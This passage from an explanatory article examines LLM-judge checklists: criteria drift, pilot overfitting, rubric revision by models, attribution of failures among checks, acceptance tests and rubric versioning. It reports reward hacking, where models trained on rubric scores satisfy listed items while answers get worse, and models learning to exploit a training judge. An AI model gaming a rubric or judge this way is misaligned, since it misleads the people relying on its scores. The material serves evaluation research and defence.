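| None (overall verdict) | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On SummEdits, each time the checklist got longer, it caught some more bad summaries but also failed some more good ones. On RAGTruth, adding the last four checks failed many more faithful texts and caught no more unfaithful ones.

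One RAGTruth question asks why Oracle has two chief executives. The source passages say that Larry Ellison stepped down and named two successors. Annotators judged an answer giving this as the reason to be faithful, but it failed two checks, one against inferences beyond the source and one against unsupported answers. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers failed the inference check. That check was arguably stricter than the model's own instructions, under which a claim was supported if the source directly implied it.

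The format also mattered here. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful texts. It evidently passed otherwise sound answers despite a borderline inference, which the all-must-pass rule did not allow.

### Criteria that change during grading

People who write guidelines may not know exactly what they want until they have graded some texts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. The main task was to check how well a model extracted names, such as those of people and companies, from tweets.

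Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to relax this to most items. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also have to grade some outputs before they can work out what those criteria should be.

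Grading also exposed ambiguities. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character. The check matched the second person's grades but not the first's. The first person clarified the criterion only after grading several outputs.

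A team that locks its checklist before grading anything may lock in a rule that its own graders would soon have relaxed. Grading a pilot batch first may reduce this risk but doesn't remove it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. One participant in their study who had skipped this step said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first," but participants who started by grading also kept refining their criteria afterwards. Shankar and colleagues compare this to how teachers change a rubric as they see more assignments and then regrade earlier ones.

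Hasanbeig and colleagues automate the pilot with a system that collects several AI attempts at a task, grades them with a draft rubric and looks for differences that no criterion covers. In the workbook example, one attempt fills the Total column with formulas and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Both get the same score under the draft rubric, although only the formulas will update when the data change. The system adds a criterion for this difference, grades the attempts again, and then freezes and hashes the rubric.

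### Learning or overfitting?

A pilot may teach graders something about the task, or it may only tie their criteria to features of the texts they happened to see. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after a study of ten experts (dietitians and math teachers) and ten lay users. Participants wrote criteria for answers to a prompt, read three AI-written answers, and then revised or added criteria.

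Some of the criteria that dietitians added after reading the answers look like learning. For example, one dietitian ruled out two specific diets after an answer recommended them. Other additions, such as a new demand for a bulleted list of foods, may reflect the particular answers they read. The average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 before they read the answers to 0.6 afterwards, while the number about understandable wording rose from 0 to 4.2. The answers may have drawn attention away from follow-up questions without making them less important.

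Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the later criteria produced better scores, so their study can't show whether those criteria reflect learning or overfitting. The *RubricCraft* experiments offer a little more evidence. AI reviewers audited 19 rubric repairs prompted by the attempts of three different models, and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. The harmful repairs included accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

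A school could divide its pilot essays into two batches, revise the checklist using one, and test it on the other. A new item is more credible if it also distinguishes good essays from poor ones in the second batch. The guidelines should also support the item, because a pattern can hold in both batches and still be irrelevant to what the school wants to assess. Neither batch should include essays that the school will later grade for real.

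### Answers nobody foresaw

The larger set of security reports included 12 that omitted a real weakness outside the planted scenario. In the payroll environment, for example, another account's access keys hadn't changed for 400 days. The hand-written checks covered only the scenario their author had in mind, and they passed all 12. A different checklist included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. With Sonnet as the judge, it caught all 12.

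An open question of this kind leaves more to the judge's interpretation. It worked well here partly because the judge could compare the report with a complete inventory, whereas an essay grader has no list of everything a good essay might contain.

A fixed check can also reject a good answer that its author didn't foresee. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a task that asked for typed-in numbers to be replaced with formulas where appropriate. One AI system linked a cell to another cell with the same value, 0.053. The benchmark's own program compares cells with a reference workbook, and it rejected the result because cells outside the requested changes differed. The *RubricCraft* rubric accepted equivalent links and gave the result full marks.

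Fixed checklists also have a theoretical limit. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some possible standard of quality has no correlation with the resulting scores. This is a good argument against using one checklist for every kind of task, but a much weaker one against using a checklist for one kind of essay, because the proof doesn't show that teachers hold such a standard.

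### Writing to the checklist

A writer may also know the checklist and aim for its items. This happens on a large scale when developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well on a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after such training. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges of the same class without it preferred the original model's. The trained model met more of the listed criteria, but its answers became less precise, less relevant or wordier, which the rubric didn't penalize.

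A better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric, because the judge may already be applying the rubric correctly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies a different problem, in which models exploit the judge. It grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the scores indicates that the model has learned to satisfy the training judge in particular. But if both judges use the same rubric, a missing criterion won't create a gap.

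Students get less practice against a judge than a model in training does, but they and their tutors can still learn patterns that score well. To satisfy items C07 and C09 in the RULERS essay checklist, a student might quote any relevant sentence and follow it with a stock explanation. Keeping the items secret would make this harder, but students would then not know clearly how the school grades them.

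A team can look for such loopholes before it locks the checklist. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one model write an answer that satisfies every criterion but is bad in some other way. In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Once an independent judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. These steps repeat for up to seven rounds.

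An LLM judge using the resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Revising the rubric with ordinary answers instead of deliberate attacks reached 72.8%, so the attacks helped. Each repair could add an unjustified demand, and the two tests for accepting a revision don't include grading a good answer, so a team that uses this method should also check that good texts still pass.

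### Matching items to clauses

The most direct way to guard against added and missing criteria is to record which clause of the original guidelines supports each checklist item, and which items cover each clause. The team can then see which items have no basis in the guidelines and which clauses the checklist omits.

*RubricRAG* (2026) defines measures for both, using a reference rubric of $m$ criteria $c_i$ and a generated one of $n$ criteria $\hat c_j$. If $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two criteria are and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match, they can be written as

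$$\text{Missed} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \mathrm{sim}(c_i,\hat c_j)<\tau\Big], \qquad \text{Hallucinated} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_i \mathrm{sim}(c_i,\hat c_j)<\tau\Big]$$

If 4 of the guidelines' 25 clauses match no checklist item, the missed share is 0.16. If 1 of the checklist's 20 items matches no clause, the hallucinated share is 0.05. A team needs both figures, but the unsupported items that Hong and colleagues counted correspond only to the hallucinated share.

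A checklist item and a rubric clause can have similar wording but different meanings. Item C01, for example, would probably match the rubric's clauses about point of view, but it doesn't cover how well the essay develops one. A person therefore has to read each pair and decide whether the item requires more or less than the clause.

Ideally, that person helped write the guidelines or has long experience applying them. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any answers, so that the answers don't shape the standard. If time allows, the experts can review answers later. The experts in their study supplied details that were missing from the models' criteria. For a breakfast cereal, a dietitian set numerical limits for sugar, fiber and protein, while a model's criteria required only a detailed assessment of added sugars.

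Using a rubric without this review can be worse than using no rubric. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of choosing between two answers, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Experts should also say which terms they left vague on purpose. Some participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues kept criteria broad to show where people needed to discuss a case. Compiling such a criterion into a narrow question removes that discussion.

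### Separate error rates and human referral

Next, the team should test the checklist on texts whose quality it already knows, and report the results for good and bad texts separately. A single accuracy figure can be very misleading. If a share $p$ of the test texts are bad,

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{good texts passed} + p\times\text{bad texts caught}$$

The generated security checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports and rejected 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set with nine flawed reports for every correct one, but 52% on a balanced set. Test sets often contain mostly flawed texts because researchers build them by planting errors.

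In the *RubricCraft* experiments, Hasanbeig and colleagues found that their rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets and failed none of those that the benchmark's program accepted. Rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets and failed 2.6% of the accepted ones. Some of the spreadsheets counted as wrong may have been right, because the audit found errors in the reference workbooks.

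A team can find some bad items without labeled texts. If almost every text fails an item, the item may require something the guidelines don't. It may also be a valid test of excellence that few texts pass, so someone should read several of the failures before deleting it. An item that every text passes may still be worth keeping, because it may catch a rare but serious fault.

A person should still grade some texts, including those whose grade depends on a deliberately broad criterion or on an item that is hard to support with evidence from the text, and those that take an approach the checklist doesn't cover. To find others, a school could have a second LLM judge grade a sample of essays without the checklist and refer those where the two verdicts differ sharply to a teacher. The second judge may be wrong, so its verdict should only trigger the referral. The teacher then grades the essay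 from the original guidelines and records which clause decided the grade, or that none did.

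## Revising a locked rubric

A school that locks its essay checklist may later find that item C09 requires more explanation than the guidelines do, or that students have learned a stock phrase that satisfies it. The guidelines may change, or graders may refine their criteria as they read more essays. Each of these is a good reason to edit the checklist, but scores from before and after the edit are not directly comparable.

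Suppose a judge gives an essay 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on a trait's five items, with the 0 on C09. The total is 6 of 10 points, or a 4 on the RULERS scale of 1 to 6. If the school relaxes C09 and the same essay gets a 2 on it, the total rises to 8 and the trait score to 5. If the average then rises next year, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether students are writing better or the rubric got easier.

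Even rewording a prompt can change the scores. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring prompts, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

### Model review without human labels

Asking a model to find faults in a checklist is an easy way to improve it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tests this on the security reports with planted flaws. Asgari and colleagues asked a model to review the checks for ambiguity, gaps, and report flaws that no check would catch. The model revised the checks four times without seeing any labeled reports.

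The hand-written checks initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, they passed 5.6% in one series of revisions and 11.1% in another. After Haiku's revisions they passed 5.6%, and after Sonnet's they passed 63.9%. Much of the drop came from revisions that required advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task. In the payroll environment, three of the revised checks each failed every correct report. One required a recommendation to close the folder, another required a mention of missing logs on a second account, and the third required a mention of at least one minor weakness.

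Asgari and colleagues also started from a checklist that human judgments had improved. They gave Opus the judge's answers on 36 labeled reports and asked it to work out the standard behind the labels. They told Opus that security analysts had supplied the labels, which actually came from the planted flaws. That single revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to just over 80%. Opus made advice optional and added the open question about other weaknesses in the inventory, which caught all 12 reports with an unforeseen omission.

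Further review without labels then removed the changes that had come from the labels. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every environment, and its checklist caught only 3 of the 12 omissions in one series and 1 in the other. Sonnet turned the question into a closed list of expected items, and its checklist also caught 3. Haiku kept the question but sometimes wrote the answer into it, and its checklist caught 8.

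The explanations for these edits sounded reasonable. Opus called the open question "the vague completeness check" and objected that its example, which mentioned weaknesses in credentials and key management, hinted at weaknesses that didn't exist. But the old access keys in the payroll environment were such a weakness. They were in the fuller inventory used for grading, which Opus didn't see during this review. A person who read only the explanation would probably have approved the deletion.

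Requiring the model to keep the same number of checks didn't prevent the drift. Allowing it only to delete or merge checks prevented the drift at least on the security reports, where the hand-written checklist shrank from six checks per environment to four and passed every correct report. On the SummEdits summaries, merging produced longer checks, and the checklist passed 70.6% of the consistent summaries, down from 78.4%. There were only 51 such summaries, so the drop could be due to chance.

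The results on RAGTruth, which has human labels, follow the same pattern. Learning from labels raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of review without labels lowered it to 46.4%. All the revisers were Claude models, so other models might drift toward different demands.

Letting the model write its own tests didn't help either. In one experiment, it wrote 72 test reports with an expected verdict for each, and the judge's verdicts matched at least 71 of these in every round. The checklist still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model had put advice into the test reports that were supposed to pass, so its tests contained the same mistake as its checks.

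### Dividing a failure among the checks

Before deleting a check, a team needs to know what the check contributes. Counting its failures can mislead, because three checks may all fail the same bad report when one would have been enough. Asgari and colleagues therefore divide each failed report equally among the checks that failed it. If $F_i$ is the set of checks that report $i$ failed, the share for check $j$ is

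$$\phi_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/|F_i| & \text{if } j \in F_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among participants. If we add the checks to an empty checklist in random order, the report passes until we add the first check from $F_i$, and each check in $F_i$ is equally likely to be that one.

A check's catch credit is the sum of its shares of flawed reports, and its blame is the sum of its shares of correct reports. A check has a unique catch when it is the only one to fail a flawed report. For example, a checklist might have three checks: whether the report mentions the public payroll folder (A), whether it mentions that logging is off (B), and whether it recommends a fix (C).

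| Report | True label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | B | B gets 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | B, C | B and C get ½ each |
| 3 | Flawed | A, B, C | A, B and C get ⅓ each |
| 4 | Correct | C | C gets 1 in blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

The catch credits are 0.33 for A, 1.83 for B and 0.83 for C, which add up to the three flawed reports caught. C has more credit than A, but the team can delete C without missing any flawed reports, because B also fails reports 2 and 3. Deleting C also lets report 4, which is correct, pass. The team has to keep B because nothing else catches report 1.

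These figures would also allow the team to delete A, even though it checks for the most serious problem in the environment. A has no unique catch only because no labeled report omits that problem and nothing else. A check may score low because the test reports never needed it. The shares also depend on the other checks. If only two checks catch a report, the team can delete either one but not both, so it has to recalculate the shares after each deletion.

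The calculation needs only the judge's stored answers, but it assumes that an answer doesn't depend on which other checks are in the prompt. That was nearly true here. Putting a check in a shorter or longer list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, about as many as rerunning the same list did. Weaker judges' answers depend much more on the other checks, so a team that uses a weaker judge should test the assumption first.

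Equal division applies only when a text must pass every check. RULERS averages the answers, so before rounding, each item's share of the loss in a trait score equals the points the essay lost on that item.

Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. By this method, 78 of those had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame. The models deleted many useful checks and kept or added ones that failed correct reports.

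### Acceptance tests for revisions

Asgari and colleagues tried four rules for deciding which edits to accept:

- **Regression test:** accept the whole revision only if it loses fewer than two correct passes and fewer than two catches on a set of labeled texts, and misses no unforeseen omission that the old version caught.
- **Origin freeze:** forbid any deletion or rewriting of checks that came from a person or from human labels, and reject new checks that fail more than half of all texts.
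- **Attribution test:** reject the deletion of a check with a unique catch, any new check with blame, and any rewrite that loses a unique catch or fails another correct text.
- **Combined test:** apply the attribution test and the origin freeze together.

The table shows how the rules performed when Claude models revised the checklists, either freely or with a fixed number of checks. The first column gives the worst result among the security series that started from the hand-written checklist, and the second gives the worst among those that started from the checklist taught with labels. Each of the last two columns covers a single series that also started from a checklist taught with labels.

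| Rule | Correct security reports passed | Unforeseen omissions caught | Faithful RAGTruth answers passed | Consistent SummEdits summaries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checklist | 95.8% | 100% | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| Accept everything | 5.6% | 8.3% | 48.2% | 58.8% |
| Regression test | 70.8% | 100% | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| Origin freeze | 83.3% | 100% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Attribution test | 83.3% | 25% | 58.9% | 64.7% |
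| Combined test | 91.7% | 100% | 71.4% | 68.6% |

(The security figures for accepting everything cover all 12 environments. The other security figures cover the 8 that the regression test didn't use.)

The regression test rejected every revision in nine of the ten security series. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict in the four environments with test labels, but the revised rubric then failed many correct reports in the other eight. The attribution test failed on the unforeseen omissions because each environment had only one example. The researchers hid a report's label when scoring it to keep the comparison fair, so they had no evidence that the open question caught anything. They recommend at least two labeled examples of every rare flaw.

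The combined test kept nine of the ten security series within 5 points of their starting quality. The tenth started from the checklist taught with labels, and Sonnet had rewritten its open question so heavily that the software treated it as a new check. The new check failed one correct report in each environment, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On SummEdits, the combined test recovered only about half of the loss. Much of what the labels had taught there was in clauses within older checks, and freezing whole checks only partly protected them.

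### Edits that pass validation

A revision can also pass its tests and still make the judge less accurate on the texts it is meant to grade. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) report that natural-looking edits that kept the original criteria preserved a judge's performance on standard benchmarks but lowered its accuracy in the area of intended use by up to 27.9%. The edited rubrics led the judge to systematically favor some kinds of answer over others, and a model trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same bias.

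The texts used to test an edit should come from the material the checklist will grade. A school that tests a revision on essays about car-free cities learns little about how it will grade essays on the Seagoing Cowboys. The school should test each prompt separately and read the essays whose scores changed, even if the overall QWK is the same. An edit that keeps every criterion needs the same tests as one that adds a criterion.

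### Freezing the whole rubric or only some checks

RULERS freezes the whole bundle, which rules out drift and keeps scores comparable but also preserves mistakes. If Asgari and colleagues had locked their first model-written checklist, it would have kept failing about 94% of correct reports.

Freezing only the checks that came from human labels allows the rest of the rubric to be repaired, but the overall standard can still change. When a text must pass every check, adding a check can only make passing harder. On RAGTruth, the origin freeze protected all ten taught checks, but the share of faithful answers that passed still fell from 71.4% to 53.6% because of checks the model added. The checklist can also grow too long. In the payroll environment, the combined test kept all six hand-written checks but accepted so many new ones that the list roughly doubled.

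In these experiments, a complete freeze would usually have done at least as well as the combined test, because review without labels rarely improved anything. The one clear exception was another RAGTruth series, in which the attribution test alone accepted rewrites that raised the share of faithful answers passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and the share of unfaithful answers caught from 89.3% to 92.9%.

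The two kinds of freeze can be combined. A school can lock the whole checklist during grading and reopen it only when it has new human judgments to learn from. During the revision, a model may propose changes to any check, but only a person may approve changes to checks that came from human labels. Those checks shouldn't be permanent, since the guidelines or labels behind them may turn out to be wrong.

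### From a proposed edit to a new version

The proposal should name the item, the new wording, and the guideline clause or graded text that justifies the change. Shakur and colleagues' OASIS grading platform offers a more elaborate process for important rubrics. Three models analyze an item separately and criticize one another's analyses, and a final step recommends what to change, with the reasons and trade-offs. The evaluator can accept the recommendation, modify it, or ask for another round, and can try the new version on a sample recording. This may produce better proposals, but agreement among models can't replace human labels, as the 72 self-written tests showed.

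Next, the school grades labeled essays with the old and new checklists and counts the changes in each direction. When Sonnet revised the hand-written security checks, 12 correct reports went from passing to failing, and none went from failing to passing. If the edit had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 12 going the same way would be $2 \times 0.5^{12}$, or about 0.0005.

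The school also needs to grade the same set of essays under both versions to measure how the scores changed. Testing organizations make similar comparisons when they revise a test. When the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) revised its long-running reading and mathematics test in 2004, it randomly assigned students to the old or new form. Its *2004 Bridge Study* found that the differences in results came from the new form's inclusion of students who needed accommodations, and the agency concluded that it could continue its trend line.

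*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists this design alongside one in which the same people take both forms. The second design suits an LLM judge particularly well because a judge that starts each call afresh doesn't remember the first grading, whereas a student may tire or learn from the first test. The school should regrade the essays under the old checklist too. The stored scores may come from an earlier version of the model, in which case the school could mistake a change in the judge for an effect of the edit.

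The choice of essays affects how much the comparison can show. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe two common ways to choose old answers for rescoring: an equal number from each score level, or numbers in proportion to the original scores. A proportional sample of ASAP 2.0 essays would contain hardly any 6s, so a change at the top could go unnoticed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) likewise recommends spreading the shared items across the old score range when a benchmark changes. If a straight line relates the new scores to the old, the standard error of its slope is roughly

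$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter around the line, $s$ is the standard deviation of the old scores and $n$ is the number of essays. Doubling the spread therefore gives the same precision with a quarter as many essays.

The school then refits the calibration map, because the old map takes answers to the old items as input. If the guidelines haven't changed, the existing human scores still apply, and the school can calibrate both versions to the same human scale. Otherwise, people have to score the calibration essays again.

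When there are few human scores, a simple correction to the judge's scores may be safest. Sunkavalli compared methods for calibrating twelve judges on 100 essays scored on a 1,000-point scale. Adding a constant reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and also adjusting the spread reduced it to 154. Matching the whole distribution of scores, as RULERS does in its last step, reduced it only to 178. These figures concern different judges, but a new checklist needs the same kind of correction.

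Calibration can align the averages and still leave individual essays far from their old scores. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) proposes a rule for AI benchmarks. If the candidates scored under both versions all shift by about the same amount and keep their order, the two versions can be linked as one series, with the evidence published alongside. Otherwise they are separate series. A uniform half-point rise in essay scores would be easy to correct. If half the essays rose by a point and the rest didn't move, the average would also rise by half a point, but no single correction would be right for both groups.

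Once the edit passes, the school issues the bundle with a new version label and hash. It keeps the old bundle and its calibration map, and records the reason for the change and the results of the comparison. It should also use the old version to finish grading any exam already under way, so that the same checklist applies to all students in the same session.

### Version numbers that mark a break

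In Drupal's evaluation project, raising the first part of a rubric's version number marks scores from the old and new versions as not comparable. Each question includes the rubric version it uses, as in `rubric/support_tone@1.0`, so readers can still see which wording produced an older result.

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 AI tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out its rules for version labels such as 3-A in *Task Versioning*. The number rises whenever a change to the scoring, prompts or data could make results non-comparable. The letter, which doesn't reflect changes to scores, rises when old commands may stop working. Each new version also needs a changelog entry.

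Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the risk with a test of machine learning skills. Version 4-B gave models more time per task than 3-A did, so a newer model's higher score under 4-B might come partly from the extra time. The guide suggests running the older model again on the new version or running the newer model on the old one. For essays, that means regrading last year's work with the new checklist or also grading this year's work with the old one.

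A school could raise the main version number for every change to an item, a score description or the aggregation rule. It might make an exception for a corrected typo if answers on the shared essays differ no more between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version.

An old version of a rubric should stay enabled for as long as someone may need to repeat or challenge a result. Drupal lets users disable a rubric without deleting it, but any question that refers to the disabled rubric then falls back on the question's own written criteria. Rerunning an old test could therefore produce scores based on a different standard.
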